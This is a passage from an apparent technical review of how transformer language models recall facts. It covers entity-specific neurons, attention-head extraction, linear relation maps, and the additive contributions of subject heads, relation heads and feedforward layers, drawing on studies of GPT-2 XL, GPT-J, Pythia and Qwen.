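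If this argument is right, it limits only one kind of explanation. The computation could still have a recognizable structure. For instance, each neuron might provide weak, independent evidence about the sport, which the network adds up. The link between names and sports also isn't purely arbitrary, because some surnames, and perhaps a name's cultural origin, are informative about the sport. Nothing in training particularly favors an easily interpreted lookup, but training could still produce one, for example one in which some athletes have their own neuron.

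### Neurons for individual entities in newer models

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report such neurons in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. For each of 200 popular entities, they looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the entity's name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 percent of the entities. The top neuron for Barack Obama was in layer 2 and also responded to most misspelled and reworded versions of his name.

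Multiplying that neuron's activation by −3 cut a normalized measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same intervention selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 entities. A negative multiplier pushes the vector away from Obama, so the drop is larger than it would be if the neuron were only switched off.

Yona and colleagues also tried to restore recall by activating a neuron. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector there to an average over many entities, and then activated one entity's neuron. For questions the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer appeared in its top five tokens 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent with the average vector alone or with another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which somewhat inflates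 the success rate, but not enough to explain the whole gap.

The Pythia results don't rule out such neurons. The nine-fact test covered only Michael Jordan and only layers 2 to 6, whereas some of the Qwen neurons were in layers 0 and 1. Yona and colleagues also found the effect more often for popular entities, and it was weaker in the six other models they tested. A model may represent a few famous names with single neurons and the rest in superposition.

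Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence that neurons are a useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they report that feedforward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into interpretable features. But a neuron that stands for Obama explains mainly how the model recognizes him. The model must still get his spouse and birthplace from that neuron's output or from later layers, and Yona and colleagues don't trace how it looks up each one.

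## How attention heads extract one attribute

In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head reads an athlete's sport from the name's position and writes it to the last position, but the prompts used to show this allowed only three sports. Geva and colleagues studied the same step in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using CounterFact, which has more varied relations. They asked whether attention moves the attribute itself to the last position, as in the three-step account, or only the subject's identity, which a feedforward layer at "by" would still have to turn into "Apple".

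### Extraction events

For each layer, Geva and colleagues project the attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary. They then compare its top token, $t'_\ell$, with the token that the model finally predicts, $t^*$:

$$t^* = \operatorname{argmax}_w\, (\mathbf{x}_N^{L} E^{\top})_w, \qquad t'_\ell = \operatorname{argmax}_w\, (\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell} E^{\top})_w$$

If the two are the same, they call it an extraction event. In the example, layer 33 would have an extraction event if its attention output at "by", taken on its own, gave "Apple" the highest score in the vocabulary. The same test works for feedforward layers, with $\mathbf{m}_N^{\ell}$ in place of $\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell}$.

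In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer had an extraction event on 68.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for feedforward layers. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7 and 41 percent. The attention events happened in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject also does the most damage. So in most prompts, the information that these layers take from a subject token such as "Music" already encodes the answer, such as "Apple", which is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the rival account.

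In GPT-2 XL, an average of 2.15 attention layers per prompt had an extraction event, or about three among prompts with at least one. Several layers therefore tend to write the same answer. Some of them may only be repeating it, since a head at "by" can attend to its own position and pick up an answer that an earlier layer wrote there.

A layer that ranks "Apple" second doesn't meet the criterion, although several such layers could add up to the right prediction. One layer out of 48 is enough for an event, however small its output, so an event doesn't prove that the layer decided the prediction. Coincidence is not a serious concern, because 48 random draws from 50,000 tokens would include the answer only about 0.1 percent of the time.

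The role of the feedforward layers is less clear. Geva and colleagues write that attention had extracted the answer earlier in 17.4 percent of "these examples", meaning those with a feedforward event, and never extracted it in another 10.2 percent. Taken literally, this would mean feedforward layers usually extracted the answer first. If the percentages refer to all prompts instead, they account for nearly all of the 31.3 percent that had a feedforward event, and attention was usually first. The second reading fits better with their conclusion that attention is the main mechanism. On either reading, between 20 and 30 percent of the correct predictions had no extraction event of any kind.

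### Blocking the subject and the relation

Geva and colleagues repeated the count while using attention knockout to stop the last position from attending to chosen positions:

| Positions blocked | Attention extraction rate, GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Non-subject positions before the last | 42.1% | 44.4% |
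| The last position itself | 39.4% | 46.7% |
| All except the last subject position and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| All except the first position | 0% | 0% |

In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the rest of the prompt did almost exactly as much harm as blocking attention to the subject. It should have done little harm if the heads wrote out whatever was most prominent about the subject. The heads therefore need something from the rest of the prompt, as well as the enriched vector at "Music", to put "Apple" first. In GPT-J the subject mattered more, but blocking the other positions still removed about two fifths of the events.

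The near tie in GPT-2 XL is not a good measure of how much the relation contributes. The non-subject block includes the last position, and leaving that position open raises the rate from 31.5 to 42.1 percent. Many of the blocks also remove the first position, which hurts predictions regardless of which token is there.

About 30 percent of prompts still had an extraction event with the subject blocked, perhaps because the subject's information took another route or because the answer was easy to guess from the relation.

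### Selection or copying

The attention heads don't pass on the subject vector unchanged. If "Apple" were already the top token at "Music", they would only have to move the vector to "by". Geva and colleagues checked this by looking up the answer's rank in the projection of the subject vector for each extraction event. The average rank was 999.5, whereas in the attention output it is 1 by definition.

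A rank of about 1,000 in a vocabulary of 50,000 is still in the top 2 percent, as one would expect if the early layers had added information about the owner. The rank could also vary widely between cases. If the answer ranked 10th in nine cases out of ten and 9,905th in the other, the average would still be about 1,000, but in most cases the heads would have had only a few higher-ranked tokens to suppress.

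It's also uncertain whether the heads choose among rival attributes. The vector at "Music" may encode the owner clearly, but in a direction that the output matrix $E$ doesn't map to "Apple". A head would then mainly convert that direction into one that $E$ does map to "Apple". Head 20 in Pythia may work this way. Choosing and converting both count as extraction, and the rank doesn't distinguish between them.

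### Giving later heads an early subject vector

Geva and colleagues tested whether attention heads need the enriched subject or could find "Apple" from the name alone, which would make enrichment a side effect. They saved the subject's vectors at layer 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 or 20 and fed them to the attention heads of later layers in place of the current, more processed vectors.

In GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's vectors with ones from early layers lowered the extraction rate by up to 50 percent. Doing the same at the other positions lowered it less, which suggests that the information the heads use from those positions is present within the first few layers. This fits the attention knockout results, in which the relation's information arrived before the subject's.

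Much of the gap closes in the first layer, for all positions. With the bare embeddings of the non-subject tokens, the extraction rate was 0.05, but with their vectors from layer 1 it was 0.59, not far from the normal 0.68. Subject enrichment can't explain this jump, because tokens such as "is owned" don't name an athlete or company. Perhaps later heads can't use bare embeddings, and GPT-2 XL's first layer builds a second embedding of each token, as Pythia's does. The layer 0 result is therefore poor evidence that the heads need attributes, and the later starting points are more informative.

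A head in layer 35 never normally receives a vector from layer 5, and this mismatch could lower extraction by itself. The other positions provide a rough control because they have the same mismatch, but extraction falls less there. This control doesn't show whether the heads need the added attributes or only a name that earlier layers have combined into one entity.

### Subject-attribute mappings in the heads' weights

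Even with early subject vectors, many extraction events remained, so the heads may supply some associations themselves. Geva and colleagues looked for these associations in the weights. They multiplied each head's value-output matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides:

$$G^{\ell,h} = E\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, E^{\top}$$

$G$ has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "iPod" and column "Apple" estimates how much the head would raise the score of "Apple" if it put all its attention on the bare embedding of "iPod". For each extraction event, they checked whether the answer was among the ten highest entries in any of the subject tokens' rows.

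They found such a head for 30.2 percent of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. Chance would produce far fewer. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so for a subject of four tokens the search covers 25 × 4 × 10 = 1,000 entries. Random entries would include the answer about 2 percent of the time. That estimate treats all tokens as equally likely, and a fairer baseline would pair each subject with another subject's answer for the same relation.

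The mappings in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 of its 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10 percent of the prompts, and the strongest entries in their matrices covered hundreds of associations. One of these heads, in layer 43, links "Blackhawks" to "Chicago" and "Helsinki" to "Finnish". Another, in layer 36, links "Korea" to "Seoul".

Some entries look like facts. For the baseball player Barry Zito, a head in layer 33 maps the fragment "ito" to "Baseball", "MLB" and "pitcher", and for the iPod Classic, a head in layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple". Others are closer to guesses from the form of a name. For Philippus van Limborch, the mapping behind the answer "Amsterdam" starts from "van", and a frequently used head in layer 31 links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish". Such a head would give the same answer for an invented person,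 so these associations, although they are in the weights, aren't stored facts about the subject.

The link from "iPod" to "Apple" is visible in a head's weights without running any feedforward layer, which is evidence against Meng and colleagues' assumption that attention only copies what feedforward layers have stored. But the heads can't replace the feedforward layers. A head's output is a linear function of the vector it reads, so it can't perform the non-linear step that combines a first name and a surname into one person.

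Feedforward layers plausibly identify what the name refers to and add facts specific to it, while heads store regular associations that many subjects share, such as the one between a country and its language. This would help explain why 60 to 70 percent of events have no visible mapping, because $G$ describes a head reading bare embeddings, but in practice the head reads an enriched vector. For the same reason, even when a mapping is visible, the model may not have used it. The evidence supports storage in both kinds of component, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much each stores.

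### How the relation can guide a head

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* splits a head's output at the last position into contributions from each source token. The last subject position $s$ contributes $A_{Ns}\,\mathbf{x}_s W_{VO}$. The matrix $W_{VO}$ is the same for every prompt, and when a prompt begins with the subject, the causal mask prevents $\mathbf{x}_s$ from containing information about the relation. The relation can therefore change only the attention weight $A_{Ns}$, which scales the contribution. For example, a head that maps "Music" to "Apple" can't map it to "headphones" when the correct answer is a product.

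The relation can still select an attribute by changing which heads attend to the subject. The query comes from the vector at "by", which already carries information about ownership. Heads that write owners could then attend to "Music", while heads that write products attend to some uninformative position. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the term Q-composition for this kind of influence, in which an earlier layer's output changes where a later head attends. It contrasts this with V-composition, in which the earlier output changes the information the later head moves.

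Alternatively, the relation can add its own contribution to the output. A head that attends to "owned" or "by" could promote company names in general, whatever the subject. As an invented example, suppose the contribution from "Music" raises the score of "headphones" by 4 and "Apple" by 3, and the contribution from "owned" raises "Apple" and "Microsoft" by 2 each. "Apple" then has the highest total, with 5 against 4 for "headphones" and 2 for "Microsoft", although neither contribution alone would rank it first outright.

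Blocking attention to "owned" disrupts both routes, since it removes what the heads read there and alters the queries of later layers. Blocking the last position, "by", from attending to itself is a little more informative, because it leaves the query in the first blocked layer unchanged. A head computes that query directly from the vector at "by". Yet the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell from 68.2 to 39.4 percent. The vector at "by" therefore seems to supply information that the heads read, in addition to influencing where they attend. That information could come from the relation itself or be an answer that an earlier layer had already written.

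Both routes appear to exist in Pythia 2.8B. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) reports that some heads write "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about his country. The relation affects these heads at most through their attention. The paper also found other heads that add contributions from the relation.

### Linear maps from subject to attribute

The two routes have a simple mathematical form. Suppose that the relation alone determines the attention weights in some layer. The attention output at the last position is then

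$$\mathbf{a}_N = \mathbf{x}_s \underbrace{\sum_h A_{Ns}^{h} W_{VO}^{h}}_{W_r} + \underbrace{\sum_h \sum_{c \neq s} A_{Nc}^{h}\, \mathbf{x}_c W_{VO}^{h}}_{\mathbf{b}_r}$$

If the other positions carry no information about the subject, this multiplies the subject vector by a matrix $W_r$ and adds a constant $\mathbf{b}_r$. Switching heads on and off changes $W_r$, and the relation's own contributions make up $\mathbf{b}_r$. Real attention weights also depend on the subject, and later layers process the result further, so experiments are needed to tell whether the whole computation from "Music" to the answer is close to this simple.

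For many relations it is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treated everything between the subject vector $\mathbf{s}$ at a middle layer and the final vector at the last position as one function $F$. They approximated it by its tangent at a known subject $\mathbf{s}_0$. With vectors written as columns, so that the matrix comes first,

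$$F(\mathbf{s}) \approx F(\mathbf{s}_0) + W(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0) = W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $W$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output entry with respect to each input entry. They averaged $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ over eight example subjects per relation, so the map comes from the model without any training. They call the map faithful for a new subject if it gives the same first token as the full model.

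The averaged Jacobian $W$ underestimated how much GPT-J's output changed from one subject to another. The actual change was 2.5 times as large as predicted for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for capital cities. The researchers therefore multiplied $W$ by a scaling factor, 2.25 for GPT-J, which raised the average agreement with the model from 43 to 59 percent. The constant term alone, without $W$, agreed with the model 17 percent of the time.

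Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only examples that the model answers correctly. For 48 percent of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answers for a majority of the subjects. In GPT-J, agreement was 84 to 87 percent for capital cities, depending on the prompt's wording, and 41 to 46 percent for people's occupations. For companies' chief executives, no linear method they tried exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J could name the executives of dozens of companies. Agreement was lowest for relations whose answers are names of people or companies, so the owner of Beats Music may well be a hard case.

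The same comparison gives some independent support for enrichment. Maps built on the subject's bare embedding matched the model's output much less often than those built on its middle-layer vector. Adding a constant to the subject vector without multiplying that vector by $W$ also did worse, which again suggests that extraction transforms the vector.

To check that the model uses the directions that the map picks out, they ran the map backwards. To change Miles Davis's instrument from the trumpet to the guitar, they took the final vectors $\mathbf{o}$ for Davis and $\mathbf{o}'$ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and shifted Davis's subject vector by

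$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of $W$. GPT-J then answered "guitar". Such edits succeeded 81 percent of the time on average, with the layer and the inverse tuned for each relation, and did about as well as replacing the whole subject vector with the other subject's. The edits usually worked better than the maps predicted answers, so a successful edit doesn't require the whole computation to be linear.

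The subject vector can also hold the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence a third time. GPT-J ranked the true answer first on only 2 percent of them, but the linear map applied to the last mention of the subject did so on 54 percent.

These results don't isolate the attention heads, because $F$ also includes the later feedforward layers at both positions. The maps describe the result of extraction more than its mechanism. How well they work also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, the map for athletes' sports worked on subject vectors from layers 7 to 17 but failed abruptly on later ones, perhaps because those mostly encode information about the next token. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), using newer methods,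 likewise found that linear structure for more abstract properties is strongest in the middle layers.

### Why some relations fit better than others

The differences between relations persist in a newer model. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted the same kind of map to OLMo-3-7B and got 87.5 percent agreement for capitals but 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They also measured how readily the model produces the answer when the prompt says only that the subject "is known for" something. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the map's success. Linearity may depend less on the relation than on how prominent the attribute already is in the subject's representation. The attributes rate, the original measure of enrichment, had a near-zero or negative correlation with the map's success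 in all seven models they tested.

Some failures and successes come from the data. OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the dataset's university questions, and a map that also outputs "University" counts as correct. In other cases the model seems to confuse the person with someone else. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which better fit the rabbi Henry Sobel.

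A poor fit also doesn't prove that the attribute is missing from the subject vector or encoded non-linearly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to predict an answer's row of the output matrix from the subject vector and tested them on new subjects. For companies, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.58 at the best layer (the score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second). This figure isn't comparable with the 6 percent for chief executives, because the probes were trained and covered several relations. But it suggests that a tangent to the model's own computation can miss information that a linear probe can read.

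### Whether the matrix or the constant carries the relation

Rohweder and colleagues also tested which part of the map depends on the relation. They took pairs of relations about the same subjects, such as a country's capital and its largest city, and combined the constant from one relation with the subject term ($W\mathbf{s}$, scaled up) from the other. All the countries in the test have a capital that isn't their largest city. The table shows how many subjects got the right answer for the relation that supplied the constant:

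| Relation | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Swapping the subject term made little difference, apart from the drop for largest cities. Across 500 different sets of reference subjects, the swapped term stayed within one or two subjects of the original on average. So for these pairs, the constant accounts for most of the difference between the two relations. Of the two routes, this looks more like the relation adding its own contribution than switching between heads.

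However, the relations in each pair are very similar. Both relations about countries have a city as the answer, so the same heads could extract both, and a pair such as capital and currency might give a different result. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) made broader comparisons by applying each relation's complete map to the subjects of every other relation, in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Maps transferred between relations whose answers are the same kind of property. In GPT-J, three maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait reached about 65 percent accuracy on one another's subjects. The maps generally failed when two relations had no property in common.

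Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as a country or a gender, and isn't specific to one relation. Gender has few possible answers, so part of the transfer between relations could come from favoring a common answer. Their result is compatible with the swapping experiment. The matrix may pick out a broad kind of attribute, for example through heads that specialize in places, and the constant may favor one attribute of that kind over another, such as the capital over the largest city.

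## Separate contributions from subject and relation in Pythia

If the relation makes its own contribution to the answer, this should be visible in the scores that individual model components give to possible answers. Chughtai and colleagues looked for such contributions in Pythia 2.8B, using prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They tracked the correct answer, "Italy", along with words that are associated with the Colosseum but aren't countries, such as "Rome" and "ancient", and countries unrelated to the Colosseum, such as "Albania" and "Egypt".

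Many experiments on recall can't detect a contribution that depends only on the relation. The Google DeepMind team's path patching, for example, swapped outputs between athletes in different sports. If a head raises the scores of basketball, baseball and football by the same amounts for every athlete, swapping its output changes nothing, so the head seems to play no part. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of research on name-copying in GPT-2 small, which compared the scores of two names and so left out how the model comes to predict a name at all.

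### Splitting a score by source token

Because the residual stream is a sum, the final score of a token $w$ is a sum too:

$$z_w = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbf{x}_N^{0} + \sum_{\ell,h}\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell}\mathbf{m}_N^{\ell}\Big)\cdot\mathbf{e}_w$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_w$ is the token's row in the output matrix, and $\rho$ is the factor by which the final normalization divides the vector in that run. Direct logit attribution measures each component's contribution by its term in this sum. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, this term is $\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell,h}\cdot\mathbf{e}_w/\rho$.

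A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so its credit splits exactly into one part for each position $c$:

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbf{a}_N^{\ell,h}\cdot\mathbf{e}_w = \sum_{c\le N} D_w^{\ell,h,c}, \qquad D_w^{\ell,h,c} = \frac{1}{\rho}\,A_{Nc}^{\ell,h}\,\mathbf{x}_c^{\ell-1}W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\cdot\mathbf{e}_w$$

A head's subject contribution is the sum of $D$ over the tokens of "The Colosseum", and its relation contribution is the sum over the tokens of "is in the country of". For example, the subject contribution of head 22 in layer 23 raises the score of "Italy" by 0.960, and its relation contribution raises it by 0.304.

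The split shows which position a head reads from but not where the information originated, since the relation tokens may pass on information about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues consider the split meaningful for their short prompts but warn that it may mislead in longer texts, where models move more information between positions.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

The researchers averaged each head's subject and relation contributions to the correct answer over all prompts with the same relation. They call a head a subject head if its subject contribution is more than ten times its relation contribution, a relation head if its relation contribution is more than ten times its subject contribution, and mixed otherwise. They acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Head 8 in layer 26 counts as mixed, but its subject contribution is about 9 times its relation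 contribution for the Colosseum and about 21 times for the Eiffel Tower.

Subject heads write attributes of the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. Head 17 in layer 22, for example, specializes in basketball. It attends strongly to Michael Jordan's name whatever the relation, and less strongly to the names of athletes in other sports. It therefore writes "basketball" even when the prompt asks for his country, which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. Head 20 in layer 16, the most important head in the Google DeepMind study, is also a subject head for sports.

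To test what subject heads can extract, the researchers multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by each head's value-output matrix, as if the head gave that token all its attention. Head 2 in layer 17 produced "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum. Head 9 in layer 21 produced "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer, but "fight" for the Colosseum. This head evidently extracts a category broader than sport, so a label such as "sport head" describes only what it does on sports prompts.

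Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many of its possible answers, largely regardless of the subject. On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the top tokens of the most important relation head include "territory", "countries", "England" and "Netherlands", while "France" ranks eleventh. To check whether these heads depend on the subject, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five with their outputs from a prompt about another subject. This did not hurt performance on average for sports, but for countries it slightly reduced the model's preference for the right country over the other subject's.

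Mixed heads read from both the subject and the relation. When head 15 in layer 22 processes "Tom Brady plays the sport of", it raises "football" by 0.893 through the subject and by 0.561 through the relation. Unlike relation heads, mixed heads often favor the correct answer even in the part of their output that comes from the relation, probably because the relation tokens have already picked up information about the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, the answer's rank in this part got worse in 11 of 18 cases, stayed the same in four and improved in three. In head 22 of layer 23, "Italy" fell from first place to sixteenth.

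### Feedforward layers that promote every answer

The feedforward layers at the last position act much like relation heads but cover more answers. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the tokens whose scores they jointly raise most include "Niger", "Zimbabwe", "Haiti" and "Guatemala". On the prompt about England's capital, the top tokens include "Budapest" and "Oslo". The correct answer often ranks low among these tokens, and the scores vary little from one subject to another.

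It may seem odd that raising "Niger" helps the model to answer "France". The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities:

$$\frac{p(\text{France})}{p(\text{Paris})} = \exp(z_{\text{France}} - z_{\text{Paris}})$$

If the feedforward layers add $k$ to every country's logit, the ratio of a country's probability to a city's grows by a factor of $e^k$, while the ratio between France and Niger stays the same. Uniform promotion therefore helps the model choose a country over a city, but not the right country. In practice the layers promote some countries more than others, but these differences are nearly the same for every subject.

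This describes only part of what these layers do. For some relations, replacing their outputs with those for another subject changed the prediction through later layers, which Chughtai and colleagues leave unexplained. They also do not establish what drives the promotion, but suggest that the feedforward layers respond either to what relation heads write or directly to the relation information.

In newer models, last-position feedforward layers can also favor one answer over another of the same type. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* studied questions such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in a given year, where the correct answer is "Real Madrid" for 2010 and "Juventus" for 2020. In one experiment, the researchers took only what the last position reads from the year in one prompt and added it to a prompt about another year. This recovered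 up to 49 percent of the difference in preference between the two answers. When they froze the last-position feedforward outputs, it recovered at most 1 percent, so these layers favor one club over another once they receive the year.

### Adding the scores

The subject and relation contributions can together produce an answer that neither ranks first. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the model can choose among only four tokens. The subject contribution is everything that attention heads read from "The Colosseum". The relation contribution is what they read from "is in the country of", plus the output of the feedforward layers.

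| Illustrative scores | Italy | Albania | Rome | ancient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject contribution | 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Relation contribution | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |

With the subject contribution alone, the model would answer "Rome" and give "Italy" a probability of 34 percent. With the relation contribution alone, it would answer "Albania" and give "Italy" 36 percent. With the two added together, it answers "Italy" with a probability of 81 percent, because the relation contribution raises "Italy" above "Rome" and the subject contribution raises it above "Albania".

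Pythia's ranking for this prompt fits such a sum. "Italy" ranks first in the whole vocabulary, "Albania" second, "Rome" third, "Egypt" fourteenth and "ancient" thirty-fourth. A mechanism that picked out only one attribute wouldn't obviously rank both an unrelated country and an Italian city so high.

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each directly raise the correct answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and their sum favors the correct answer even when individual components rank another answer first. Their example is a test for divisibility by six, in which one circuit adds a point if a number is divisible by two, another adds a point if it is divisible by three, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is above zero only for multiples of six, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by six. Two copies of the same circuit wouldn't count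 as additive, because the second would only make the model more confident.

### What becomes of selection

In the three-step account, attention heads use the relation to select the matching attribute. In Pythia 2.8B, much of this selection happens only when the contributions to each answer's score are summed. Heads also write unrequested attributes into the last position, but these end up with lower scores than the correct answer because nothing else adds to their scores. The relation contributes directly to the correct answer's score, besides any effect it has on what heads read from the subject.

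Other parts of the three-step account still hold. The subject heads depend on an enriched vector at the last subject token, and the model needs information from the relation. The additive mechanism would also explain why, in GPT-2 XL, blocking either the subject or the rest of the prompt removes about half of the extraction events.

Some selection also happens through attention. Head 2 in layer 17 attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant among their examples.

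Later evidence suggests a larger role for the relation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* examined four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the relation altered how strongly each head attended to the last subject token, far more than changing the year did. The researchers selected the 10 percent of heads whose attention to this token depended most on the relation, and removed what those heads read from it. This changed the top prediction in 52 to 67 percent of prompts that the models had answered correctly. Removing the contributions of random heads, matched for size, changed it in 8 to 12 percent.

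The two findings can both be true, because a head may attend more to the subject for one relation than another and still write an attribute that becomes the top prediction only after other scores are added. But the findings differ on how much these changes in attention matter. The newer models are larger, their prompts contained five worked examples, and removing a contribution also captures its effects through later layers. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so the Pythia result doesn't establish that selection through attention is generally minor.

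The reversal curse is the tendency of models trained on "A is B" statements to fail when asked for A given B. Chughtai and colleagues propose, as a partial explanation, that such training strengthens a path that enriches A's tokens and extracts B from them, but not a path from B to A. They have only indirect evidence for this.

### How much each source contributes

To estimate how much the mechanisms matter, the researchers removed each one's direct contribution to the final scores while leaving the input to later layers unchanged. Later components therefore couldn't compensate for the loss. The table shows how much the prediction loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability) rose for four of the relations:

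| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Landmark's country | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Product's company | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| Food's main nutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Removing the relation heads raises the loss on a landmark's country from 0.51 to about 4.1, which means the answer's typical probability falls from 60 percent to less than 2 percent. Relation heads also matter most for the company behind a product, the relation most like the ownership of Beats Music. Subject heads contribute little for sports, but this is partly because seven of the ten most important heads for that relation are labeled mixed, and these heads also read the subject.

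Over the whole dataset, subject heads contribute 18 percent of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and feedforward layers 30 percent. These shares leave out several components that lower the score. They also don't account for how much each mechanism raises the scores of wrong answers. If the correct answer is Italy and the feedforward layers raise the scores of Italy and Albania equally, the increase for Italy counts toward their share but doesn't make the model any more likely to prefer Italy to Albania.

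Direct attribution measures only what each component adds directly to the answer's score, so it ignores indirect effects. It gives no credit to the early feedforward layers at the last token of "Colosseum", although the subject heads depend on what those layers add. It also gives no credit to a component that only changes where later heads attend.

The evidence also comes from a small dataset of 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, with 6 to 15 subjects for each. Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, although it usually ranked first. They favored relations with clear-cut answers, such as countries and sports, partly because these common words make single heads easier to interpret. The additive account still held for less common kinds of answer, but single components often promoted those answers less clearly.

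All three types of head also appear in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, but the separation is less clean in Pythia 6.9B. Head 6 in layer 26 attends only to the relation, yet it promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. So in this larger model, the relation tokens already contained information about the athlete's sport, and the head's apparent contribution from the relation came partly from the subject. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

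### Identifying the relation from head outputs

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* tested whether the outputs of attention heads reveal which relation a sentence expresses, using three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received a sentence with the names of two entities blanked out and had to write out the sentence with the names filled in. For example, one sentence described an actress as the mother of a blanked-out person. The researchers recorded what every head added at the position just before the second name.

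They then trained a linear probe to tell five relations apart, using five examples of each. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models:

| Information given to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of each head, kept separate | 90–91% |
| Full attention-stage vector, heads not separated | 75–87% |
| Part of each head's output read from the subject's last token | about 65% |
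| The same part, summed over all heads | about 60% |

The part that heads read from the subject's last token therefore lacks most of what lets the probe recognize the relation. This fits the finding in Pythia that relation information reaches the last position from other tokens. Keeping the heads separate also helps the probe, presumably because different heads respond to different relations and summing their outputs makes those differences harder to detect.

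The 65 percent figure doesn't isolate the relation's effect on what heads read from the subject. The model had already processed the sentence with its blanks, so even the vector at the subject's name could contain information about the relation. Subjects also differ by relation, since a constellation question is about a star or galaxy and a question about someone's child is about a person. But the figure may be too low because the dataset sometimes marks the wrong words as the subject. In one sentence it marks "World Serpent", while the probe relied on "Jörmungandr", another name for the same creature.

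The advantage of separate heads depends on the amount of training data. With one training example per relation, the probe was 38 to 43 percent accurate on separate head outputs, compared with 59 to 66 percent on the full attention-stage vector. The researchers also used the training examples to preselect up to 3,000 features per relation. Performance also fell when they used all 16 relations and allowed either order of subject and object. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99 percent for constellations but only 41 percent for spouses.

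A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover the relation from these vectors, but not that the model uses that information or that the heads promote the relation's answers as Pythia's relation heads do. For example, a head could pass on the words "mother of" without raising the score of any name. The researchers also traced the probe's decisions back to individual heads and tokens, but they stress that this explains the probe and not the model's computation.

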